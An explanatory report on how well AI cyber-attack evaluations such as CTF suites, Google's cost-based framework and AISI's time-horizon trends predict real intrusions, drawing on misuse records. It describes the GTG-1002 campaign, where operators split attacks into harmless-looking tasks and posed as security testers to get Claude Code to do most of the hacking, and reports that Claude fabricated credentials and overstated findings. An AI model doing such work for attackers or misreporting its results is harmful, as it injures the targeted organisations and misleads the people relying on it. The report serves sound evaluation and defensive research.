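# Checking AI Cyber-Attack Evaluations Against Real-World Outcomes

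## What a proxy task is and what it would take to check one

AI cyber evaluations test how far an AI model can carry out an attack on a computer system or help a person do so. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run them before releasing a new model, as does the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most capable models. The results inform decisions about who may use a model, under what restrictions, and how urgently everyone else should fix their systems.

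Suppose a new model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises and its predecessor solved 30%. Decision-makers cannot tell from the exercises alone what this doubling means for a hospital or a water company. The exercises are proxy tasks, which are repeatable tests whose results stand in for something nobody can measure directly, in this case success in real cyber attacks. Decision-makers care about operational outcomes on real systems: how many intrusions attackers attempt and achieve, how long they take and how much damage they do. Checking a proxy task means finding out whether its scores are a good guide to those outcomes.

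### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually has four stages. First, the attackers find targets, for instance by scanning the internet for machines that run outdated software. Second, they get in through a software flaw (a vulnerability), a deceptive email to an employee (phishing) or a stolen password. Third, they move through the network, because the first machine they reach is seldom the one they want. They gather more passwords and wider permissions along the way, and often leave a back door so they can return. Fourth, they carry out their goal, which may be to copy data, encrypt it for ransom or wreck the system.

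The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, calls this sequence the cyberattack chain. Security staff often use a finer catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, which sorts real attackers' techniques into tactics such as credential access, defence evasion and lateral movement (moving from one machine to the next). A real attacker has to succeed at every step of the chain, but Bengio and colleagues note that most evaluations test isolated skills.

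### How the tests work

The standard proxy task is the Capture the Flag exercise, or CTF, in which a player proves success by retrieving a hidden string (the flag) from a deliberately vulnerable system. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes one widely used set, Cybench, which has 39 challenges from four competitions for humans. The challenges cover cryptography, website flaws, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and several other skills. The AI agent works in a sealed-off environment and submits a string, and a program checks it against the right answer. In that study, each agent had three submissions per challenge, and its score was the average over three runs.

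This kind of scoring is easy and leaves little room for argument, which explains much of its appeal. But the exercises are artificial. Unlike someone breaking into a company, a CTF player knows that a flaw exists and that exploiting it ends the game. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a study of AI agents for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses), notes that real work means exploring noisy targets, choosing where to focus and telling valid findings from dead ends. CTFs test little of that. They also vary enormously in difficulty. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one. Models have improved since, but a percentage score still means little unless the reader knows which exercises it covers.

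A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or models can practise multi-step attacks. It is closer to a real intrusion than a test of separate stages, because the model has to link the stages. Its builders still decide what the network contains, whether anyone defends it and what the goal is.

Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model. A language model by itself only produces text, and the scaffold gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model under Meta's safety framework, lists as a limitation that its agents had only basic command-line tools, while many real tasks call for several specialised ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, outsiders have reportedly built scaffolds that drew more cyber ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found.

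The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, and it measures the computation allowed. Some testers set the limit in money instead. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) capped each attempt at $3 and counted any attempt that exceeded the cap as a failure. A criminal hoping for a $100,000 ransom would have reason to spend more than that.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account monitoring meant to stop misuse. Testers often switch them off to measure the worst the model could do. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reviews one evaluation that ran without the filtering programs that guard the public product. A high score may therefore overstate what someone could get from the model through an ordinary account, but not what an attacker could do with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run where the developer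 can't monitor them. Tight budgets and plain tools make a score lower than what a determined attacker could get from the model, while the absence of safeguards and defenders makes it higher, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

Even a perfect measure of a model's abilities would not show its uplift, which is the difference AI makes to an attacker's success, speed or cost, compared with the same attacker without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading AI organisations contradict one another in how they use the term. OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, means a change from one model version to the next. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) aims to quantify uplift by having agents attempt Cybench challenges alone, which doesn't measure how much better a human attacker would do with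 an agent.

A direct measurement requires randomly assigning people to two groups, one with AI and one without. Even then, the comparison can be compromised if the group without AI is exposed to it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that these participants may come across AI-written material in an ordinary web search or consult a commercial chatbot after hours, and both are no less likely in a study of hacking.

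### Reliability and validity

Psychologists met the same problem with tests of personality, which nobody can observe directly either, and AI evaluators have borrowed their vocabulary.

- *Reliability* is how far a test gives the same result when testers repeat it under the same conditions. If the same model solves 12 of 20 challenges on Monday and 4 of the same 20 on Tuesday, the test has low reliability.
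- *Construct validity* is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A hacking challenge whose published solution sits in the model's training data measures memory.
- *Content validity* is whether the tasks in a test cover the activities that matter in real attacks. A suite of cryptography puzzles and website flaws leaves out movement through a company network.
- *Concurrent validity* is agreement with an outside measure taken at the same time. A cyber range has it if the models that do best there also do best, in the same month, in authorised break-ins on live systems.
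- *Predictive validity* is agreement with an outside measure taken later. A test has it if January's scores forecast how well attackers who use those models fare over the rest of the year.

Concurrent and predictive validity are the two forms of criterion validity, where the "criterion" is the outside measure. They differ only in when that measure is taken, as *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) explains. Some papers, including *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), treat construct validity as the overall goal and the other kinds as evidence for it.

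Reliability is the easiest of these to establish and the easiest to overinterpret. A benchmark can reproduce its score every time and still miss most of what it should cover (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). Many test designers don't even check reliability. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 published language model benchmarks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity. Those benchmarks span all subjects and date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures describe language model benchmarking in general more than cyber testing today.

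Checking content validity means comparing the tasks with a list of what attackers do, and candid developers find gaps. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* calls its own exercises "partial proxies" that under-sample what matters in company networks. Criterion validity is much harder to check because the natural criterion, a full record of real attacks and the part AI played in them, does not exist.

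### Why capability is only part of risk

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda, two researchers at the technology company Cisco, argue against treating solved tasks as direct evidence of danger. They start from the three textbook steps of risk assessment, which are identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. Building a benchmark identifies a hazard. Running it shows how reliably the model performs the task, which is only part of what is needed to estimate frequency. The estimate also requires knowing whether attackers will use the model, which in their account depends on whether AI cuts costs, lets an operation grow, removes the need for technical skill, and gets past existing defences. The consequences depend on who adopts the tool, whether the attack is new, and whether it brings in people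 who could not attack before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models write fluent emails for almost nothing, but two sources show no surge in phishing after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably never the bottleneck. They also cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible reply, which would mean that a test of persuasive writing measures the wrong skill.

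This evidence is only suggestive. Totals of reported attacks would not show a change in how many people fall for each email, and the two researchers acknowledge that adoption might simply be slow. Later evidence is mixed. A year afterwards, Bengio and colleagues judged it very likely that AI had contributed to a rise in phishing and deepfakes. The British government's annual *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 38% of businesses had experienced phishing in the past year, down from 42% two years earlier, although interviewees thought such attacks had become easier to carry out and more numerous.

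Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three leading models of 2024 on 100 neutrally phrased questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot during an attack. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the questions and answered 33% to 55% correctly. The researchers rated the risk as moderate, lower than those numbers alone might suggest, because this kind of help speeds up known techniques but doesn't let a complete novice run an attack from start to finish. They acknowledge that no question covered initial access or lateral movement. The models and scores are now out of date, but evaluations should still include this kind of reasoning about what a score means for risk.

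A line of arithmetic captures the argument:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success per attempt × loss per success

The formula holds by definition for a completed year if the chance of success is the share of that year's attempts that worked and the loss is the average over those that worked. Forecasting the factors is difficult, and a capability test provides direct evidence about only one of them.

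A proxy task that tests one stage of an attack is an imperfect guide to whether the whole attack will succeed, because the chance of success depends on every stage. In an invented example, an attacker finds a target 90% of the time, gets in 20% of the time, moves through the network 50% of the time and reaches the goal 80% of the time. If the stages are independent, 7.2% of attempts succeed. An AI tool that makes the search for targets flawless raises this to 8%, while one that doubles the chance of getting in raises it to 14.4%.

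The table, whose numbers are also invented, applies the formula to the model whose test score doubled from 30% to 60%.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 1,000 | 2% | £50,000 | £1 million |
| After: the bottleneck lies elsewhere | 1,000 | 2% | £50,000 | £1 million |
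| After: each attempt is twice as likely to work | 1,000 | 4% | £50,000 | £2 million |
| After: the same, and new attackers join in | 5,000 | 4% | £50,000 | £10 million |
| After: new attackers join in, but defenders repair flaws faster | 5,000 | 0.4% | £50,000 | £1 million |

The bottleneck might lie elsewhere. For example, the test might measure the discovery of unknown software flaws, while the criminals in question get in with stolen passwords. The jump to £10 million comes mostly from the number of attempts, which the test doesn't measure. In the last row, attempts rise fivefold but harm doesn't change, so an analyst who counted attempts would reach a different conclusion about the year from one who counted losses.

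Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that researchers have to set priorities, even though risk frameworks, including their own, miss things. They are responding to the objection that broad testing is worth having as an early warning because nobody can predict which capability will turn dangerous. Their example of wasted effort is research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool an image classifier). The founding paper has more than 18,000 citations, but they point to a striking absence of documented cases in which a malicious actor used the mathematical technique behind these inputs to do harm in a working system.

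The objection looks stronger now than it did then, because the low adoption seen in 2023 did not last. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (December 2026) reported that attackers had adopted agentic offensive frameworks as key tools in their operations. These frameworks are software that lets an AI model plan an attack and run conventional hacking tools against a target.

### Why outcome data are scarce

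Some victims never notice a breach, and many who do don't report it. The survey by DSIT and the Home Office counts only breaches that organisations identified and were willing to disclose to it. Of the organisations that had identified one, 40% of businesses and 36% of charities had reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the organisation. Losses are even harder to measure. The median business put the cost of its worst breach at £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. The statisticians warn that very costly incidents are rare, vary a great deal and are hard for a survey of this size to capture. Since the loss in the formula is an average, a handful of these incidents could outweigh all the others.

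AI use also leaves few traces. Lindsay Kaye of the security firm HUMAN Security, interviewed in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), looks for signs such as tidy comments on every function, uniform log messages and occasional emoji. The comments disappear when the author compiles the script into machine code, and a careful human can produce any of these signs. Investigators of live attacks have to infer AI use from behaviour. ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* covers a case in which commands were rewritten faster than a person could type. In NCC Group's *International AI Safety Report* (2026), Chris Anley, the security company's chief scientist, expected AI to show up in incident data as faster and more competent attackers, though a talented human crew would look much the same. He thought the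 signal might be hard to detect at first.

Nobody can observe how the same attack would have gone without AI, either. The attackers might have succeeded a week later, given up, or picked another victim, and investigators cannot learn which from forensic work on the servers. Rising incident totals do not help much, since they may reflect better detection, as Bengio and colleagues observe.

### What can stand in for a full record

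There is some evidence about what attackers attempt. Developers' records of accounts banned for misuse show what real attackers ask for, but not what they do with another company's model or an open-weight one. Reports on individual incidents add cases from the victims' side, but these are skewed towards incidents that someone detected and chose to publish.

More of the evidence bears on the chance of success. Timed tasks that skilled humans have also completed measure a model's ability by how long the same work takes a person. Randomised trials add the missing comparison with people working without AI, though their results apply with less confidence to people and tasks outside the trial. Simulated networks show whether a model can link the stages of an attack. Authorised tests on live systems are more realistic because nobody designed the targets to be beaten. AI agents under test have also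 sometimes reached real organisations that were not part of the exercise. These incidents are real-world evidence of a sort, but they are hard to interpret because nobody planned them.

Evidence is scarcest for losses, so analysts rely on models that combine test scores with expert judgement and whatever incident data they have. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as new evidence arrives.

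Decisions that governments and developers make based on test results also belong on the list, because they show how much weight people with access to unpublished evidence will put on a score. But these decisions make the tests harder to check against real attacks. If a developer restricts a model because of its test results and the restriction works, the predicted attacks never happen, and the test will look wrong when compared with the incident record.

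## Google's and Anthropic's records of misuse as a guide to what to test

AI developers keep records of the people they catch misusing their models. These records show which parts of an attack real attackers use AI models for, so they can improve a test long before anyone can use them to check its scores. In 2025, Google DeepMind used such records to help choose the tasks for a cyber evaluation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since published its own records, which outsiders can use to assess whether Google chose well.

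### From 12,000 misuse attempts to 50 tasks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The dataset they name covers how known state-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, Google's AI model. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025), which tracks such groups, had studied their use of the Gemini web application through human review and analysis by language models.

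An attempt in this sense is much smaller than an attack. Users researched a published vulnerability, asked for a more persuasive fraudulent business email, or asked for a command that shows which addresses a network's administrators connect from. One intrusion could involve dozens of such requests, and many requests may not have led to an intrusion.

Rodriguez and colleagues combined this dataset with a public database of major cyber incidents and with breach investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. They looked for types of attack that are common, do serious damage and stand to benefit from AI, and settled on seven:

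- *Phishing*, whether sent in bulk or tailored to one person.
- *Malware*, including ransomware and self-spreading worms.
- *Denial of service*, which floods a system until it stops responding.
- *Man-in-the-middle* attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties.
- *SQL injection*, which slips database commands into a website's input fields.
- *Zero-day* attacks, which exploit a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.
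- *Cross-site scripting*, which plants malicious code in a web page for other visitors to load.

Many of the incidents cited as examples, such as Stuxnet (2010) and WannaCry (2017), predate AI chatbots. These older incidents add evidence of what does damage to the misuse data, which covers what attackers try to do with AI.

The next step was to find the bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that take the most time, money or skill. These stages keep most people from attempting a sophisticated attack. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI is that it could greatly reduce what those stages require. They propose tracking the time, money and skill needed for a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods.

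To find the expensive stages of an attack, the researchers recruited ten offensive security experts from Google and chose thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. Colleagues reviewed the estimates. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year and called any stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

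| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks (of 13) in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | Builds the malware and other tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% |
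| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines remotely | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | 5 | 17.6% |

(The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all thirteen attacks.)

Building the tools took the largest share of the total cost, averaging $206,700, or about five months of one expert's salary. Breaking in through a flaw, the stage that gets much of the attention in AI cyber tests, took about a tenth. Ten employees of one company estimated these figures for thirteen famous attacks, and a single case can distort them. For example, the last stage had the highest average cost in dollars, $525,000, but that falls to $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. An ordinary ransomware gang may also face quite different costs from the people who built Stuxnet.

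Rodriguez and colleagues selected 50 challenges for the test from the unpublished library of Pattern Labs, a company that builds cyber evaluations. Some require the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service. Others require it to work without alerting security software, or to reach a broader goal in a simulated network. The challenges cover a wider range than a standard CTF collection.

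The test still falls short of covering all seven attack types. Phishing and denial of service are both among the seven, but neither is among the techniques that Rodriguez and colleagues list as representative of the test. Readers can at least find these gaps by comparing the tasks with the seven types.

### Gemini's results, then and later

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could run up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 at medium difficulty and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest for staying hidden (40%) and writing malware (30%), and lowest for gathering information (11%) and exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). Because the 50 challenges were spread over four skills, a few more or fewer successes would change these percentages a lot. The model often mistyped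 commands, resorted to generic strategies or kept trying small variations on a failed idea. The researchers concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

Under the framework, testers should turn results like these into a score for how much a model cuts an attacker's costs. The published results are success rates and a chart of where costs might fall. Converting success rates into a cost score takes judgement because the two aren't proportional. A model that solves 30% of malware challenges might save an attacker nothing if the unsolved challenges take most of the time.

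Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published eight months after the framework, gives higher scores for the same 12 hard challenges. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, including two through unintended shortcuts. Google gave a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted one success as a solution, so part of the rise from 1 in 12 may come from more generous testing.

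Google had expected its models to become too capable for this test and had commissioned a harder one. Its 13 challenges extend coverage to all seven attack types and simulate whole attacks, in which the model might have to research a target, exploit a flaw, map the network and then exploit another flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the challenges. Google treated the score of 11 out of 12 on the earlier test as an early warning, and the 0 out of 13 as confirmation that the model remained below the level at which the company expects severe harm.

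The same model scored 92% on one test and zero on another, although both tests are based on the same analysis of real attacks. Records of misuse helped Google decide which activities to include, but they could not determine how difficult the tasks should be or how many stages a model should have to link together, and the score depended heavily on both.

Models have advanced further since then. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that it had tested a specialised cyber model on hard-to-find vulnerabilities in the code of the Chrome and Safari browsers. This is much closer to a professional researcher's work than most of the 50 challenges were.

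### The GTG-1002 campaign

Google's record of 12,000 attempts covers many requests but shows little of what happened after them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) follows a single operation from start to finish. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

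The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary open-source hacking tools. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, gave them to several instances of Claude, and tracked progress across sessions. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences.

People chose the targets and approved the most consequential steps: moving from research to a break-in, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude scanned systems, found vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent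 two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Claude also made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Most CTFs don't measure this problem, because a program immediately rejects a false flag and the model can carry on. Attackers inside a real network have no such program to check their results, and test designers could reflect that by penalizing false claims of success.

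Critics complained that the report contained none of the technical indicators that security companies usually publish, such as the attackers' internet addresses, domain names and digital fingerprints of their files. Defenders search their own logs for these indicators, and without them outsiders could not confirm the campaign. Anthropic published indicators for several later campaigns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), but they don't help verify this one.

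Anthropic inferred the figure of 80% to 90% from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and doesn't define a unit of tactical work. Even if the figure is right, it measures the share of the work Claude did, not uplift. The handful of successes among 30 targets is rare evidence of operational outcomes, but nobody knows how many the group would have managed without AI. Anthropic could see only what happened through Claude, so it could have missed work the group did with other tools.

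### What 832 banned accounts add

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for patterns across 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each user did with Claude to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the framework's tactics.

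These data come from a different company and model and a later period than Google's, so they can serve as a rough check on Google's choice of tasks, and they mostly agree with it. Building tools took the largest share of an attack's cost in Google's survey, and 69% of the banned accounts used Claude to develop attack capabilities, nearly always malware. Rodriguez and colleagues had warned that existing tests neglected evasion, and 84% of the accounts sought help with it. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes a Russian espionage group that had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, rebuild the malware until it went undetected.

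Part of this agreement may arise because people go to AI models for code. In Anthropic's study, 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, so malware would appear often in the records even if it mattered less to the attacks. Still, the agreement is a reason to include malware development and evasion in a cyber test.

The most common activities were not the ones that best identified the most dangerous users, so it is harder to decide how much weight each task deserves. Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could contribute, and up to 30 for the actual or potential impact. They found that using Claude for lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) did this, and their average score was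 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The risk score was only weakly correlated with the number of techniques an account used (0.27) and with technical sophistication (0.28).

Lateral movement would almost disappear from the test if designers weighted tasks by how often attackers request them, but it would be near the top if they weighted tasks by danger. The case for weighting by danger is weaker than the scores suggest, because the scores are Anthropic's own judgements, not a count of successful break-ins. Guru and colleagues report that lateral movement is among the activities with the highest weight in the scoring. They removed sophistication from the score before testing how well it predicted the rest, but an account that moves through a victim's network will tend to score highly on impact almost by definition. The finding therefore shows which accounts Anthropic considers dangerous,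 and there are good reasons to share that view, but it doesn't show that those users did more harm.

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but counting techniques would not have singled it out. It used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to the scaffold, which let Claude chain the stages of the attack together and decide what to try next without waiting for a person. ATT&CK has no entry for this behaviour. An evaluation could therefore cover every ATT&CK technique without testing whether a model can chain them together, which Gemini 3 Pro failed to do on Google's harder challenges.

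The argument about scaffolds relies heavily on one campaign, but later cases support it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Public software such as PentAGI now gives anyone who downloads it much of the same scaffold. A test that uses only plain tools will therefore understate what even an unsophisticated attacker can do.

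### Who is missing from the records

An attacker appears in these records only after using that company's model, doing something the company notices, and leaving enough detail to investigate. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because their activity was clear enough to map. Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 report as notable and novel, and says they "aren't typical misuse". The Gemini dataset covers state-backed groups that Google already knew about, so it leaves out ordinary criminals and any state group Google hadn't identified.

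Careful attackers are especially likely to be missing from these records. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* warns of attackers who pose as students in capture-the-flag competitions. Their requests resemble those of real students and of researchers running AI evaluations. A hacktivist in Anthropic's 2026 report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a model, so the activity appeared under the names of the paying customers who owned the keys. The records don't include users of open-weight models at all.

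An activity that seldom appears in these records is also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found relatively few attacks on cloud services or on Kerberos, a login system many company networks use, although both are common in real intrusions. Attackers may not need AI for these attacks, they may prefer another model, Claude may have refused to help, or Anthropic may have failed to notice. A test designer who dropped cloud attacks because of this finding could be leaving out the attacks Anthropic is worst at detecting.

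The records also change when detection methods change. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of Anthropic's study to 56% in the second, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic has since adjusted its detection systems to catch more of the techniques associated with high scores, so future records will probably contain more of those techniques even if attackers don't change their methods.

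The records can still support content validity. One well-documented case is enough to show that real attackers use AI for an activity and that a test should cover it, however unusual the attacker was. A biased sample can justify adding a task but not removing one, and it is a poor guide to how much each task should count.

### Why the records can't confirm the scores

Measuring how well a test predicts real-world outcomes requires rates, which can't be calculated from a biased sample. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company bans 100 malicious accounts in the year of an older model and 300 in the year of a newer one that scores three times as high on its cyber test. The number of attackers may only have doubled, from 500 to 1,000, if the company caught 20% of those using the older model and 30% of those using the newer one. The increase might have come from the product becoming more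 popular. The company also couldn't tell from these counts how many attackers broke into anything, or how many would have done so without AI.

Anthropic's announcement of the GTG-1002 campaign comes closest to a predictive claim by either company. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and that it had expected them to keep evolving but was struck by how fast they did so at scale. The evaluations were right about the direction of change, but they did not include a forecast of how many campaigns would follow or how often they would succeed, so almost any serious incident in late 2025 would have seemed to confirm them. A fair test would compare how attackers fared using each of several models whose scores had been published in advance.

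Checking the test would also require records newer than those used to design it. If designers choose tasks because attackers performed them in 2024, the tasks will resemble the attacks of 2024, so the resemblance is not evidence that the test works. Later records allow a better check, but attackers' methods change quickly. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in 2025 that attackers had used Gemini mostly to save time up to January, when Google published its analysis. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) had described malware in active operations that used AI to change its own behaviour while running. Designers working only from the January records would have had little reason to include such malware in a test.

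AI can also change which stages are bottlenecks. The experts in Google's survey estimated the cost of each stage without AI. If models make malware easy to write, attackers will put their money and effort into other stages, perhaps choosing victims or using what they stole, and a test built around malware will no longer measure what limits them. Rodriguez and colleagues plan for this by updating their basket as attacks change, but updates can only reflect attacks that someone has already seen.

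The delay matters most for new models, because developers most need a forecast before attackers have used a model, when the records contain nothing about it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and credited their safeguards with greatly reducing the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. All of the report's cyber cases involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

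## The AI Security Institute's timed cyber tasks and how stable their results are

AISI can test a model before its release, unlike misuse records, which cover only models already in use. AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. It summarises part of the results as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For example, a model with a time horizon of one hour at 80% succeeds four times in five at tasks that would take an expert an hour.

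Anyone comparing time horizons with real attacks first needs to know how much the horizons depend on how AISI runs the test. If a bigger token budget would triple a model's horizon, an apparent match between horizons and intrusions might result from the choice of budget.

### From expert times to a trend

AISI calls the tasks its narrow cyber suite. Each is a self-contained exercise in which the model must find and exploit a weakness, for instance in a website or a compiled program. The full suite has 96 tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Eighteen of those 70 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten.

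The time horizon comes from METR, a research non-profit that introduced it for programming in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The steps for cyber tasks are as follows, based on AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026):

1. Give each task a length. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
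2. Run each model on the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a curve that relates the success rate to the length of the task.
4. Find the length at which the curve passes through 80%. This is the model's horizon.
5. Plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. Its steepness gives the doubling time.

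Studies of this kind usually fit a logistic curve in the third step. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, run in AISI's setup with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. The model itself may take more or less than 16 minutes.

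This result doesn't determine how well the model does on longer tasks, because many curves pass through 80% at 16 minutes. The table shows two of them, using invented values for b.

| Expert's time | Success if it falls gently (b = 1, h = 64 minutes) | Success if it falls steeply (b = 2, h = 32 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 52% | 22% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 7% |
| 8 hours | 12% | 0.4% |

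If failed attempts cost a few dollars and go unnoticed, a 12% chance of finishing a day's expert work is valuable, so an attacker may care more about the bottom row than the top one.

The 80% success rate is also an average over tasks. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. A model could therefore reach 80% by always solving four-fifths of the tasks and never solving the rest. In that case, trying again would not help an attacker who faced one of the unsolved tasks.

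### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, whether it used a success rate of 50% or 80%. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Over a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

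The next two models AISI tested, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI doesn't know whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it warns that the fitted curve is not a forecast.

Because the trend rests on only a few models, one of AISI's checks was to refit the curve with each model left out in turn. The doubling time before Mythos stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounts for the trend. But this range measures only how much the February estimate depends on any one of the models already in it. AISI's estimate had fallen from 8 months to 4.7 in about three months, a much bigger change than leaving out any one model produced, and the next two models did not fit the new trend either. Anyone planning around the doubling time should allow for more uncertainty than the range suggests.

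Other groups have made similar estimates. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks in June 2025. The firm Lyptus Research later used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks.

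| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Peters, June 2025 | Cyber | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | 50% | 5.7 months since 2024, 9.8 months since 2019 |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI | Software | 80% | 4.2 months since late 2024 |

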